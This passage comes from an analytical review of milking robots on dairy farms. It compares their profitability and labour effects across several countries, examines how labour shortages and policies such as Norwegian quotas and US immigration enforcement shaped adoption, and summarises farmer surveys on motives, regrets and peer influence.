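|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | 15 | 86 | 44 |
| Livestock units | 74 | 52 | 35 |
| Livestock units per full-time worker | 36 | 23 | 17 |
| Milk per cow (kg a year) | 8,845 | 7,899 | 7,455 |
| Depreciation of fixed installations (CHF) | 33,509 | 8,404 | 3,576 |
| Income per full-time family worker (CHF) | 75,572 | 68,740 | 47,758 |

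The robot farms look the most profitable, but the advantage disappeared once Schmid controlled for herd size, region and the age of the milking equipment. With these controls, robots were estimated to lower income by about CHF 2,500 per family worker, which is not statistically different from zero. Because there were so few robot farms, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about CHF 17,000 to a gain of about CHF 12,000. Schmid wanted to match robot farms with similar conventional ones, as Hansen and colleagues did, but the two groups overlapped too little.

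Farms with newer equipment of any kind had lower income, by CHF 341 for each year newer. The lowland robots were on average 12 years newer than the parlours, which would account for an income difference of about CHF 4,100. When Schmid added depreciation back to income, the age of the equipment no longer made a significant difference. A comparison of income between farms with new robots and farms with old parlours therefore partly reflects the higher depreciation on newer equipment.

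Schmid also cites a 2018 literature survey by Örs and Oguz, in which five of seven studies found lower net income on robot farms. A second Norwegian study by Hansen and colleagues, however, linked robots to higher revenue efficiency.

### Australian farms on pasture

In Australia, where most cows graze, robots have not changed profit much. Milk SA's *Physical and economic comparison of pasture-based automatic and conventional milking systems* summarises a study by Juan Gargiulo and colleagues (2020). They compared 14 robot farms with 100 conventional farms in similar regions and with similar herd sizes over three financial years. Milk per cow and output per full-time worker were about the same. The robot farms had higher depreciation, repair and maintenance costs, but total labour costs did not differ, and operating profit and return on assets did not differ significantly.

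NSW DPI, which led the five-year Milking Edge project with the industry body Dairy Australia and the robot maker DeLaval, also reports that robot farms performed about as well as conventional ones. Each day, cows on the robot farms were milked 2.17 times and each robot collected about 1,200 kg of milk, compared with more than 1,500 kg on the Danish and Dutch farms that Markey studied. DeLaval's involvement is a reason for caution, although the project found no advantage for robots.

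Individual farms differed widely from the average. According to *Factors affecting productivity and profitability in pasture-based automatic milking systems* (2020), milk per robot and total labour explained 69 percent of the variation in profit among the same 14 farms. A simulation suggested that going from 55 cows per robot to 71, the average of the top quarter, would almost double a farm's profit. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 14 farms, but it agrees with the budgets, in which robots are most profitable when fully used.

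*Investigations into the applications and impacts of automation in pasture-based dairy systems* (Gargiulo, 2021) suggests that adoption may be low because performance doesn't justify the higher investment. Only about 1.5 percent of Australian dairy farms use robots. A farmer who expects the same profit either way has little financial reason to borrow money and learn a new system.

### Hours removed and hours moved

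A farm can use less labour per cow without anyone working much less, because the owner keeps more cows. The labour savings of 29 percent in the Netherlands and 38 percent on midsized American farms therefore don't necessarily mean that people there work much less.

In the Swiss lowlands, robot farms had 36 percent less labour per animal than parlour farms and 44 percent more animals. Their total labour was 2.08 full-time workers, compared with 2.28 on parlour farms:

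2.08 ÷ 2.28 = 0.91

So the farms with robots used only 9 percent less labour in total. The difference was almost the same on American farms with 50 to 149 cows. Operators there spent 0.19 hours per hundredweight of milk with robots, or about 41 hours per cow a year, and 0.35 hours without them, or about 64 hours per cow. Multiplying by the average herd size gives roughly 4,760 hours a year with robots and 5,220 without, which is also a 9 percent difference. These totals are approximate because they are products of averages, but in both countries larger herds offset most of the difference in labour per cow.

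Vik, Stræte and colleagues (2019), in *The political robot*, found that total workload rose on Norwegian farms after they invested in robots, because production increased. The purchase may still have been worthwhile for the farmer. The effect on dairy employment depends on whether other farms then produce less, since the milk from the additional cows replaces milk that others would have had to produce.

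Robots also create work, such as cleaning the machine and fetching late cows. After subtracting the time these tasks take, de Koning assumed an average saving of 10 percent of total labour compared with milking twice a day, though this varied widely between farms. That is a third of the saving in the Dutch accounts for 2003. According to NSW DPI, Australian farmers moved labour to pasture management, herd health and running the business. This helps explain why their total labour costs were no lower.

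Farms also differ in whose labour falls. On midsized American farms, robots were associated with 44 percent lower spending on hired labour. Operators there worked more hours with robots, 0.088 per hundredweight of milk compared with 0.063 without, which may be because owners take over the monitoring after hired milkers leave. But McFadden and Raff describe these hours as lower in their text, so either the text or their table must be wrong. In the Swiss lowlands, robot farms employed 0.42 paid workers compared with 0.75 on parlour farms, while family labour was about the same.

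### How much could selection explain?

Farms with robots may have been more profitable to begin with. The figures for American farms with 50 to 149 cows suggest this, because the advantage of those with robots came largely from cheaper feed and lower capital costs. In Switzerland, the advantage disappeared after controlling for herd size and the age of equipment. Comparisons at a single date also miss farmers who bought robots and then gave them up or went out of business, so they overstate how well the average buyer did.

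Selection can also work in the other direction. Veysset surveyed 44 of the first hundred or so French farms with robots. These farms were much larger than average, but they also had worn-out milking equipment and too little labour for their other farming activities. Farms with such problems might earn less than their size and wealth would suggest, as the American model implies. An upward correction is therefore plausible, but not necessarily one from $1.00 to $3.15.

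Existing differences between farms that adopted robots and farms that didn't probably explain much of the gap in their profits. Studies that compared similar farms mostly found that robots had little or no average effect on profit, though Norwegian farms above a certain size gained. Existing differences are less likely to explain the whole saving in labour per cow, which was also large when American farms of equal size were compared.

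Even if the average gain is positive, most farmers may be right not to buy. Suppose that three farms in an invented group of ten would gain $60,000 a year from robots and the other seven would each lose $10,000. The average gain is

(3 × $60,000 − 7 × $10,000) ÷ 10 = $11,000

but only three of the ten should buy. If those three do, a researcher who compares them with otherwise identical farms will find a gain of $60,000, which says nothing about what the other seven would earn.

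Part of the measured gain is also time rather than money. On American farms with 50 to 149 cows, lower unpaid labour accounted for $3.92 of the $9.68 difference in net returns. The family can use that time to rest or look after more cows, but it helps with loan payments only if someone uses it to earn money. In the Swiss accounts, families with robots earned no more off the farm than families without them.

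## Labour markets and public policy: comparisons and natural experiments

A farmer gains from a robot when labour costs more than the break-even wage, so robots should spread fastest where labour is scarce and expensive. This is an example of induced innovation, the idea that when an input becomes more expensive, people put more effort into inventing and buying technology that uses less of it. John Hicks proposed the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), and *Adoption of Labor-Saving Technologies in Agriculture* (Gallardo and Sauer, 2018) reviews the theories that developed from it.

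San (2023) points out in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* that the idea fits some technologies better than others. A new fertiliser raises the harvest from the same land and labour. In standard models, such a technology is worth more where workers are plentiful, so a labour shortage discourages its invention. A tomato harvester gathers the same harvest with fewer workers, so a shortage encourages its invention. Milking robots mostly resemble the harvester, although they also raise milk yields a little.

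But a farmer who can't find milkers can offer higher wages, keep fewer cows or sell the herd instead of automating. If most farmers do one of these things, scarce labour will shrink a country's dairy industry without bringing in many robots.

### Hired workers and families in five countries

The average Dutch dairy farm has 110 cows and the equivalent of 1.6 full-time workers, who cost about €40,000 a year each, according to LTO's *Sectorfiche Melkvee*. A family can do most of that work. Larger farms have to hire workers, and in 2018 they were struggling to find them. Booij (2018) reports in *Meer interesse grote bedrijven voor automatisch melken* ("More interest from large farms in automatic milking") that a milker cost about €20 an hour. Robot makers told her that the shortage was pushing farms with more than 200 cows towards robots. Johan Grolleman, a milking adviser, thought more farms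 were talking about switching than were doing it.

The counts in the same article support Grolleman. The number of farms with three or more robot boxes, which usually have more than 200 cows, rose from 292 in 2015 to 333 in 2018. These farms accounted for 41 of the total increase of 340 farms.

Large farms did have a financial reason to switch. Jan Kappers, of the accounting firm Alfa, compared a new parlour with eight robots for a farm producing 5 million kg of milk a year, or about 500 cows. Before labour, the robots cost €66,333 a year more than the parlour. At €20 an hour, they had to save at least

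€66,333 ÷ €20 = 3,317 hours a year

out of the 8,333 hours that milking took in the parlour. If each robot needed 45 minutes of work a day, as in Cabrera's budget, they would save about 6,100 hours, and the break-even wage would be only €11. Kappers warned that the remaining work needs better-qualified people, who can repair faults and be on call at night. Grolleman added that when milk prices fall, the owner of a parlour can save wages by milking more himself, while the costs of a robot continue.

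Milking labour was cheaper in the United States. The Dutch figure of €20 an hour was worth about $23 in 2018, while Salfer and colleagues assumed $16 in their American simulations. At $16, a parlour was the better choice for 1,500 cows in all four of the cases described earlier, but at $23 robots would have been better in two of them.

Immigrants do more than half of the work on American dairy farms, and the farms that employ them produce 79 percent of the milk, according to National Milk Producers Federation figures in Dairy Herd Management's *Overnight Exodus*. The article describes a family whose dairy was left with 16 workers, less than half its workforce, after an immigration audit. Crop farmers can bring in foreign workers on H-2A visas, but dairy farmers can't because the visas are only for seasonal or temporary jobs and cows need milking all year (Xie, Bradford and colleagues, 2026,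 *Dairy Producers' Priorities for Agricultural Labor Policy Reform*).

Danish farms also depend on hired workers. The average recorded Danish herd has 282 cows and would need about four full-time workers at the Dutch ratio. In Norway the average herd had 33.5 cows in 2024, according to *The trend continues*, from the Norwegian research institute NIBIO. Most farms there have no milker to lay off, so a robot mainly saves the family's own hours. High Norwegian wages still matter, because they raise what family members could earn in other jobs.

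New Zealand farmers are also short of labour, and have mostly responded with cheaper equipment. Milking takes up 43 to 58 percent of a 40-hour week there at peak season, according to research cited in *Are Milking Management Technologies Increasing the Labor Efficiency, Productivity, and Profitability* (Palma-Molina, Hennessy and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites a study in which parlours with automatic cup removal, teat spraying and sorting gates milked 43 percent more cows per hour of labour. A farmer with a seasonal herd can save many hours this way without buying robots that would stand idle in winter.

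### What American dairies did when they lost workers

Comparisons within one country are more informative when something changes the supply of workers in some places and not in others. An American programme did this by letting local police enforce federal immigration rules under agreements with the federal government, as section 287(g) of the immigration law allows. Nearly 70 jurisdictions signed up between 2002 and 2011, according to Kostandini, Mykerezi and Escalante (2012).

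Because counties joined at different times and most never did, researchers can estimate the effect by comparing changes, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = change in counties that joined − change in other counties over the same years

Permanent differences between counties cancel out, and so do national trends such as a fall in the milk price. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. In *The impact of immigration enforcement on the U.S. farming sector*, the same researchers found that the number of immigrants fell in counties that joined. They also found signs of a farm labour shortage in wages, profits, the use of labour and the choice of products.

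Charlton and Kostandini (2021), in *Can Technology Compensate for a Labor Shortage?*, studied how a labour shortage affected dairies. Farmers became more likely to use certain labour-saving technologies, and labour efficiency rose. But the number of dairies, their average size and the county's total milk production all fell. Each farm produced less milk and spent less on labour, and the main operator was more likely to have income from outside the farm. Charlton and Kostandini conclude that new technology did not fully make up for the lost workers, at least in the short run.

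Most of the technology can't have been robots, because even in 2016 only 1 percent of American dairy farms had them. Closures may also explain part of the apparent automation, as they did in the Danish robot counts, if the farms that closed were mostly ones without the machines. But closures of small, old-fashioned farms would have raised the average herd size, and it fell, so many of the farms that cut back or closed must have been large ones, which depend most on hired workers.

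A labour shock also comes when most farmers' parlours still have years of use left. Farmers can cut their herds within weeks, but for many a robot makes financial sense only when the parlour needs replacing. A study that covers a few years after the shock will therefore capture more of the herd cuts than of the switch to robots.

Ifft and Jodlowski (2022), in *Is ICE freezing US agriculture?*, studied farms of all kinds. Because counties that joined the programme may have differed from others in ways that also affected farming, the researchers used the occupancy of county jails before the programme to predict which counties would join. They reasoned that jail occupancy has little direct effect on farms. They found that spending on labour and fuel rose, farms used less land, and machines and American-born workers did not fully replace the immigrants.

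More recent survey data from the Great Lakes states show the same order of responses. Michigan State University's *Dairy farm labor shortages, adaptation strategies and preferences for workforce policy options* compares dairy farms that were short of workers with farms that weren't. The farms with a shortage were 30 percent more likely to cut milk production, 21 percent more likely to raise wages and only 6 percent more likely to adopt labour-saving technology. Some farms reported having no cows because they had sold their herds around the time of the survey. These are correlations, and a badly managed farm might both lose workers and produce less. Of the farmers surveyed, 53 percent supported a year-round visa for farm workers. Such a visa would weaken the case for buying a robot.

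### The end of the Bracero programme

Labour shortages can also affect what people invent. From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero programme let American farmers hire seasonal workers from Mexico, almost half a million annually in its later years. The US government ended the programme to raise the wages of American farm workers.

San compared 16 crops that had depended on foreign workers to different degrees, from 55 percent of seasonal labour in lettuce to 2 percent in tobacco. San used a computer search to assign 2,563 American harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 to the crops they mentioned. For each percentage point of foreign labour before the programme ended, a crop had 3.3 percent more patents a year afterwards. A crop with a foreign share 16 points higher, which is one standard deviation between crops, had 71 percent more, or about three more patents a year on top of an average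 of four.

The increase in patents peaked after three to four years and lasted for at least fifteen. Some of the first inventions were probably almost finished when the programme ended. Patents increased mainly for harvesting, which took about half of the labour, and did not increase for working the soil, which took much less. Sixteen crops is a small sample, but the result held when San predicted each crop's use of foreign workers from the distance to Mexico and earlier Mexican population of the counties where it grew.

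The inventions did not fully compensate farmers. In states that had used the programme, land in the counties that had depended on it most lost value, and the loss persisted. American farm workers did not gain either. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found that farm wages changed similarly in states that lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour and in states that lost none. Employers had adopted machines that already existed and switched to crops that needed fewer workers.

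This makes wages an unreliable measure of scarcity. Once farmers have responded to a shortage by automating or cutting back, wages may look normal, and a researcher who compares only wages will miss the shortage that caused the automation. San also infers that if AI puts people out of work, labour becomes cheaper, which reduces the incentive to develop more labour-saving AI.

The Bracero results fit the early history of milking robots, which inventors developed mainly because wages were rising. The results also suggest why the first robots suited farms with about 60 cows. Dutch inventors worked among family farms with expensive labour, while large American dairies could hire immigrants, so inventors had less reason to design a robot for thousands of cows.

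### Norway's grants, quotas and barn rules

Norwegian policy affects both the cost of a milking robot and the income a farmer can earn with it. High trade barriers protect the price of milk, and the state helps pay for new barns and equipment. Since 1983, quotas have limited how much milk each farm can sell. For a long time this made it hard for farmers to expand enough to use a robot's full capacity, and the average herd in 2000 had 14 cows.

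The table shows how much a grant and a larger quota are each worth. It applies Cabrera's American prices to a farm with one robot. The herd of 28 cows is the Norwegian average for 2018, and the 40 percent grant is an invented figure.

| Break-even wage per hour | No grant | Grant for 40% of the robot's price |
|---|---|---|
| 28 cows | $46.71 | $31.14 |
| 50 cows | $19.58 | $12.07 |

Growing to 50 cows lowers the break-even wage more than the grant does. The calculation overstates the benefit of growing because it leaves out the cost of the extra quota and of space for the extra cows. Still, it helps explain why the robot owners whom Vik and colleagues studied in Rogaland county had increased their quotas by an average of 79 percent, enough to take a farm from 28 cows to 50.

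The rules had to change before farmers could do that. From 1997 the state bought quotas from farmers who were giving up and passed some of them on. In 2002 it let farmers trade quotas privately within their region, and in 2008 it let them rent quotas. Before renting was legal, many farmers pooled their herds and quotas, partly because the state paid extra subsidies for doing so. The number of these joint farms rose from 146 in 1995 to 1,973 in 2008, then fell to 954 by 2016.

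In *The political robot*, Vik and colleagues argue that farmers bought robots mainly for an easier daily life and then expanded to pay for them, and that politicians loosened the quota rules in response. In their account, politicians did so reluctantly until a new government began to favour larger farms in 2014. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Stræte, Vik and Hansen (2017), gave politics a larger role and attributed the change in farm structure to political, economic and social factors.

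Policy may have been a necessary condition under both versions, and the later paper accepts that farms could not have grown this much under the old rules. It is harder to tell how much of the robots' spread the new rules caused. The researchers interviewed farmers from 26 robot farms in one county, so they couldn't compare them with farmers who wanted a robot but lacked the quota. The number of robot farms grew from about 160 in early 2006 to 1,376 at the end of 2014. Renting was legal for most of that period, but the machines had also become more reliable by the end of it.

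Rules on barns also limit how long it makes sense for farmers to wait. Norway stopped allowing new tie-stall barns in 2004 and plans to require loose housing for all cattle from 2034. Tie-stall farmers who want to stay in dairying will then have to pay for a new barn whether or not they buy a robot, so they only have to compare a robot with a small parlour in the same barn.

Many will probably give up dairying instead. In 2025 about 2,700 Norwegian herds were still in tie-stall barns. They held 24 percent of the country's roughly 200,000 cows, or about 18 each. If all these cows moved to barns with one robot and 54 cows, the current Norwegian average, there would be enough for only

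0.24 × 200,000 ÷ 54 = about 900 farms

The total can't grow much, because Norway produces milk almost entirely for its own market. The ban could therefore raise the share of farms with robots considerably, but mostly because other farms would close.

### Stable prices in Canada and equipment grants in Ireland

Canada manages its milk supply with production quotas, high import tariffs and a farm price based on production costs, so a Canadian farmer knows fairly well what the milk will earn while repaying the loan for a robot. That predictability matters when deciding whether to buy now or wait. In the Noord-Holland model, the largest farm needed a much bigger subsidy to buy immediately when milk prices were uncertain than when labour costs were uncertain.

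Quotas also make extra milk less valuable, because the farmer needs quota to sell it. If Cabrera's 120-cow farm couldn't sell any more milk, the break-even wage would rise from $14.77 to as much as $23. The farmer could limit the loss by producing the old amount with 114 cows and saving the cost of keeping six. Canadian farms had less need to grow than Norwegian ones. Vik and colleagues cite a study in which the median Canadian herd grew by only 10 percent with the switch to robots, from 77 to 85 cows.

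Stable prices alone can't explain why farmers adopt robots, since all Canadian dairy farmers have stable prices and only 2 percent of tie-stall barns have robots. But they may help explain why robots are more common in Canada than in the United States. Robots were in 44 percent of Canadian free-stall barns in 2023, but on only 13 percent of American farms with 150 to 499 cows in 2021. Many Canadian free-stall herds are in that size range. However, the American figure includes all types of barn, and American farmers can hire immigrants more easily.

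Ireland has subsidised farm equipment since 2015 through its Targeted Agricultural Modernisation Schemes. The third round has a budget of €370 million and includes a scheme for dairy equipment. Palma-Molina and colleagues report that Irish farmers have nevertheless been slow to adopt automated milking technology, including robots.

A grant lowers the loan payments, as in the table for Norway, but how much it favours robots depends on whether it also covers other equipment. Suppose a farmer needs new milking equipment and can choose between robots for $400,000 and a parlour for $200,000. A 40 percent grant reduces the price difference from $200,000 to $40,000 if it covers only robots, but only to $120,000 if it covers parlours too.

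Irish farmers also have less to gain from the robot itself. A grant can make one affordable, but on a grazing farm it would still have no cows to milk in winter. Palma-Molina and colleagues cite a comparison for Irish grazing farms in which robots reduced labour by 36 percent but did not raise profits, whatever the size of the farm. Their own study matched farms that had automatic cup removers, washers and feeders with similar farms that didn't. The equipment increased milk production and the margin per hectare, but had no significant effect on hours worked per cow.

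### Five countries, at least six explanations

Norway has high wages, small herds, generous grants, protected milk prices, a coming ban on tie-stalls and cows that spend most of the year indoors. The United States has cheaper immigrant labour, very large herds, less support for buying robots and no such ban. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in adoption, and adding Denmark, the Netherlands and New Zealand to the comparison isn't enough to separate their effects. With six possible causes and only five countries, a statistical model can fit the adoption shares perfectly with a large wage effect or with none.

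The causes also influence one another. High wages encourage farmers to keep more cows per worker, which changes the herd size and may favour a rotary parlour over a robot. Norway loosened its quotas partly because farmers with robots needed to grow, so the policy was a result of adoption as well as a cause. Barn type also depends on wages, because a family that can't afford help has more reason to leave a tie-stall barn.

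Denmark and the Netherlands come closest to a fair comparison, since both are in the European Union, which ended milk quotas in 2015. Danish farms depend more on hired labour, and a larger share of them have robots, as the theory predicts. Within Denmark, however, farms without robots have larger herds than farms with them, even though the largest farms usually hire the most workers. Expensive labour gives the owners of large farms a reason to automate, but they can also save labour with a fast milking parlour.

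## Surveys and interviews with farmers

Several researchers have asked farmers why they did or didn't buy a milking robot. The reasons can differ between neighbours with the same wages and rules, so national comparisons can't show them. On family farms the answers are mostly about daily life, and on large American dairies they are mostly about labour costs and cows. Farmers who decide against a robot talk mainly about money.

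### Reasons for buying and for refusing

*Adoption of the Automatic Milking System by Swedish Milk Producers* (Bergman and Rabinowicz, 2013) is based on a questionnaire emailed to about 2,200 farmers who supplied the dairy company Arla, of whom 799 (36 percent) replied. Robot owners explained why they had bought one, and about 100 farmers who had considered a robot explained why they had decided against it.

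| Reason for buying | Agree | Reason for deciding against | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better work environment | 99.6% | Too expensive | 82% |
| More time for family and friends | 88% | Needs other large investments | 74% |
| More time for other business | 86% | Hard to finance | 60% |
| Better cow health | 72% | Alarms at any hour | 59% |
| More milk | 72% | Unsure about milk quality | 50% |
| Less hired labour | 70% | Less contact with the cows | 50% |
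| Old milking system due for replacement | 66% | Good access to labour | 45% |
| Higher profit | 64% | Other large investments made recently | 44% |

Profit ranked eighth among farmers' reasons for buying a milking robot, and cost ranked first among their reasons for deciding against one. Their answers also fit the idea that most farmers reconsider their milking equipment only when it wears out.

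Other European surveys found similar motives among buyers. In a survey of 107 robot owners cited by Bergman and Rabinowicz, 67 percent said their most important reasons were social, such as flexibility, family life and health. A Norwegian study cited in *Reasons for Milking System Adoption* found that farmers invested mainly for flexibility, a lighter workload and a more modern way of life.

Large American dairies have different priorities. Lage, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Farmers’ Perceptions on Implementing Automatic Milking Systems in Large USA Dairies*, contacted 55 farms with at least seven milking boxes, roughly half of all such farms in the country, and 27 (49 percent) completed the survey. Of these, 81 percent wanted lower labour costs, 78 percent better cow welfare and 74 percent better herd performance, but only 44 percent mentioned their own quality of life. Many respondents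 were part owners or hired managers, who may not have expected a robot to change their own hours much.

*Labor Constraints and Automation Trends in California and Wisconsin Dairy Farming* (Peña-Lévano, Burney and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 farmers in early 2024. Of these, 556 (28 percent) responded, 456 of them from Wisconsin. Only 4.7 percent had robots, 14.8 percent were considering them and 80.5 percent said they would not adopt them. In both states the main attraction was depending less on employees, and the main obstacle was the price, about $250,000 per box. Some farmers thought their present system worked well enough, and others were unsure of the benefits. Farmers considering robots had more trouble finding, training and keeping workers than those who weren't interested.

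Gutiérrez-Li, Melo and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Milking Systems*, report on a 2023 survey of 2,000 farms in Wisconsin and Minnesota. The survey drew 665 valid responses (33 percent), about 6 percent of them from robot users. The published results mostly cover workers and wages, but in the researchers' interviews, Wisconsin farmers gave scarce and expensive labour as a main reason for adopting robots. SARE's *Financial Feasibility and Environmental Implications of Adopting Automatic Milking Systems*, a progress report on the same project, counts 39 robot farms. Their owners reported greater improvements over ten years in profit, costs and time with family than other farmers did, though these reports are based on farmers' impressions rather than their financial accounts.

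Robot owners may also be more likely to answer such surveys. *Automatic Milking Systems* (Peña-Lévano, Burney and Beaudry, 2023) describes an earlier pilot survey sent to 500 randomly chosen Wisconsin farms, of which 183 (37 percent) replied. Of the 172 usable replies, 34 (20 percent) came from farms with robots, while other surveys put the state's share at 4 to 7 percent. If 7 percent of the 500 farms had robots, there were 35 such farms, so almost every owner must have replied, compared with about 30 percent of the other farmers. At 4 percent, there would have been only 20 owners, fewer than the 34 who replied. Chance, or confusion about what counts as a robot, may explain part of the excess.

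### Regrets and returns to the parlour

Of the 238 Swedish farmers who had ever installed a robot, three had sold it and gone back to conventional milking. Two of the three had had a fire in the machine, and the third gave no reason. Among the owners, 92 percent would recommend a robot to others, as would 77 percent of those who thought it had lowered their profit.

These figures probably understate the failures, because the researchers wrote only to farmers who were still delivering milk.

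The large American farms were less enthusiastic. In the survey by Lage and colleagues, 54 percent would recommend robots and 38 percent said it depends. Fewer than half agreed that robots had improved the farmer's quality of life or the herd's profitability. If they could start again, 68 percent would do something differently, most often the barn's design. All 27 had consulted a robot dealer before buying and 26 had visited farms with robots, but only four had read research papers or university advice. One respondent advised listening less to the dealer and more to people who work with robots on other farms.

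Of these farms, 58 percent still used their old parlour. Most of them didn't yet have enough robots for the whole herd, and many milked sick or newly calved cows in the parlour. But 37 percent of all respondents had no plans to put the whole herd on robots. Robots milked 69 percent of the cows on the average farm, so the American figure for milk produced on farms with robots includes a good deal of milk that robots didn't collect.

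### Learning from neighbours

Farmers who know other robot owners are more likely to have a robot themselves. Bergman and Rabinowicz estimated that Swedish farmers who were average in other respects had a 20 percent probability of having a robot if they knew fewer than five owners and a 56 percent probability if they knew at least 20. They also asked farmers to describe up to two colleagues whose advice they regularly sought. The probability of having a robot was 14 percent if none of these advisers had one, 40 percent if half did and 76 percent if all did.

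Advice may have persuaded some of these farmers to buy. But farmers with similar herds and ambitions tend to become friends, and they might have bought robots without ever discussing them. Owners also get to know other owners after they buy.

Bergman and Rabinowicz tried to separate farmers' influence on one another from the similarities between them by comparing farmers of similar age, education, experience and herd size. They asked how often farmers replaced their mobile phones, as a sign of interest in technology. They let farmers name their own advisers, whereas earlier studies had assumed that neighbours influence one another. The timing remains a problem, because they recorded friendships in 2013 and compared them with robots bought as early as 1999. They acknowledge that robot owners may have influenced their advisers, or chosen them for having robots.

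*Innovation Behaviour At Farm Level* (Sauer and Zilberman, 2010) handled the timing better. It used the accounts of 241 Danish farms from 2002 to 2006, which describe each farm when its owner was deciding whether to buy a robot. It measured peer influence by the share of farms in the area that had robots at an earlier date, so a farmer's own purchase could not raise the figure.

Their model has two steps, because a robot needs about 60 cows. It first estimates whether a farmer enlarges the herd and then, among those who do, whether the farmer buys a robot. The second step has the form

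log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × neighbours' adoption + other factors

where p is the probability of buying and b measures the influence of neighbours. Another version of the model treats herd size differently and adds random effects, which are separate allowances for each of 28 neighbourhoods, each farm, each year and each type of soil and climate. The allowances are meant to absorb whatever makes farms in the same place or year alike, so that b reflects only influence.

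In both versions b is positive and statistically significant, but it is 7.1 in the two-step version and 0.4 in the version with random effects. If we treat neighbours' adoption as a simple share and ignore interactions with other factors, a share ten percentage points higher would double a farmer's odds of buying in the two-step version and raise them by 4 percent in the random-effects version. The two-step version also implies that the odds were about 88 million times higher in 2006 than in 2002, other things being equal. Such a result usually means that a model has too many variables for its data.

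The random effects don't fully control for similarities between neighbours either, because they assume that a neighbourhood's unmeasured features are unrelated to how many robots it has. If a good dealer opens in one district and sells ten robots in the first year and ten more in the next, it will look in the data as if the first ten buyers persuaded the second ten.

Farmers' answers give mixed evidence on whether neighbours influence the decision to buy a robot. Of the Swedish farmers who had thought about buying one, 88 percent considered other milk producers an important source of information, compared with 66 percent for suppliers and 51 percent for advisers. But only 34 percent of buyers agreed that another farmer's purchase was a reason for their own. Neighbours probably do have some influence, but neither study can show how much.

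### Risk

Sauer and Zilberman inferred risk from the Danish accounts. They predicted each farm's profit per cow from prices, land, capital and other characteristics, and used the prediction errors to estimate how much that profit varied. Farmers with higher expected profit were more likely to buy a robot, and those with more variable profit were less likely. Variable profit put off experienced farmers less. It also mattered less where more neighbours had robots, as one would expect if farmers learn from neighbours how a robot is likely to affect their income.

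This measures the risk a farm faced, not how its owner felt about risk. In Sweden, farmers rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Robot owners tended to rate themselves higher, but the difference mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Confidence in the industry mattered more. Farmers who expected milk production to become more profitable within five years were about 11 percentage points more likely to have a robot.

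### Flexible hours, health and succession

Farmers distinguish between an hour of milking at five in the morning and an hour of paperwork at ten, but farm accounts give both the same value. In Sweden, 95 percent of owners said the robot had improved their work environment, and the work is physically lighter. The effect on family life was smaller than they had hoped. 88 percent had wanted more time for family and friends, but 59 percent thought they had got it and 9 percent thought they had less.

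Whether someone will take over the farm also matters. Swedish family farms with a successor were about 10 percentage points more likely to have a robot, though this estimate is imprecise. Many farmers wrote that it was not worth investing with nobody to take over, and Wisconsin farmers gave the same reason in 2024. Some parents may also buy a robot to make the farm more attractive to their children, so having a successor may partly result from the purchase.

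Zhang and Melo (2025), in *Recognizing Non-Pecuniary Labor Benefits in Technology Adoption*, tried to put a price on flexible time. They mailed a survey to 1,000 farmers in the American Midwest who had no robots, and 212 (21.2 percent) completed it. Each farmer chose nine times among two robots and the farm's existing system. The robots cost $170,000 to $270,000 each, saved 30 to 40 hours of employees' work a week and freed 4 to 8 hours of the owner's time.

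From these choices, Zhang and Melo calculated that farmers would pay an extra $3,150 for a robot that saved an employee one more hour every week, and an extra $6,827 for one that saved the owner one more hour every week. Spread over a robot's life of 12.5 years, with interest, that comes to $6.37 and $13.80 per hour saved.

They conclude that studies may undervalue robots by ignoring flexibility. But budgets like Cabrera's already count every saved hour at $20, which is more than these farmers would pay for either kind. Oddly, the farmers would pay only about $6 to avoid an hour's wages, which cost them far more. They may have doubted the promised savings, or allowed for repairs and other costs that the survey left out.

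The average farmer in the experiment would not have bought a typical robot. With savings in the middle of the ranges offered, its labour benefits were worth

35 × $3,150 + 6 × $6,827 = $151,212

while the middle price was $220,000. In fact, 60.6 percent chose to keep their present system. An hour of the owner's time was worth more than twice as much as an employee's, but it made up only about a quarter of the total because the robot freed so few of the owner's hours. Six such hours a week are worth about $4,300 a year per robot. For Cabrera's two robots that makes $8,600, slightly less than the $10,000 to $25,000 that Tranel adds for quality of life.

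Farmers who had recently had trouble with labour valued saving employees' hours more than other farmers did. Half of the farmers also read that robots raise milk production by 10 percent. Reading this had no clear effect on their choices, although extra milk can determine whether a robot pays for itself. Attitudes to risk had no consistent effect either. When asked to choose between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000, 74 percent chose the certain $1,000.

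### Impressions and milk records

Farmers' impressions of a robot's effects are not always accurate. Duplessis and colleagues recruited 217 of the 530 Canadian robot owners on their contact list. For 94 of them, the researchers could compare the owner's impression of how milk yield had changed with records from just before the switch and two years after it. Of those 94 owners, 37 (39.4 percent) judged the change correctly.

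| Owner's impression | Yield rose | No clear change | Yield fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 29 | 40 | 11 |
| No change | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Fell | 0 | 0 | 3 |

This understates how accurate the owners were. The researchers counted any change between −417 and +929 kg per cow a year as no change, and the cows had averaged 9,178 kg before the switch. An owner who correctly reported a 9 percent increase in milk would have been counted as wrong. The usual gain from more frequent milking, about 4 percent, would also count as no change.

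The test is fairer without the 45 herds that showed no clear change. Of the 32 owners whose yield had clearly risen, 29 knew it, but 11 of the 17 whose yield had clearly fallen thought it had risen. Most owners also missed worsening udder health. Cell counts clearly rose in 22 herds, and only seven of those owners said so.

Duplessis and colleagues suggest that people who have spent a lot of money on something want to believe that it worked. That can't be the only reason for the positive answers, because Swedish owners were much less positive. Only 36 percent of them reported more milk per cow, and 32 percent said that profit had fallen, while 18 percent said it had risen. Recent and long-time owners gave nearly the same answers, although Norwegian accounts show an advantage after about four years.

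### Fewer workers or more cows

The same kind of robot can have quite different effects on employment. In *Diversity in agricultural technology adoption*, Schewe and Stuart (2014) studied small and midsized farms in the American Midwest, the Netherlands and Denmark. Owners used their robots in different ways, with different results for family members, employees, cows and finances. Schewe and Stuart attributed these differences partly to debt, the local labour market and how willing a farmer was to hand over control to a machine.

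In the Swedish survey, 29 percent of owners had fewer employees after installing a robot, 41 percent had the same number and 18 percent had more. Meanwhile, 71 percent had more cows, and none had fewer. As in the Swiss and American accounts, larger herds probably used up much of the labour saved per cow.

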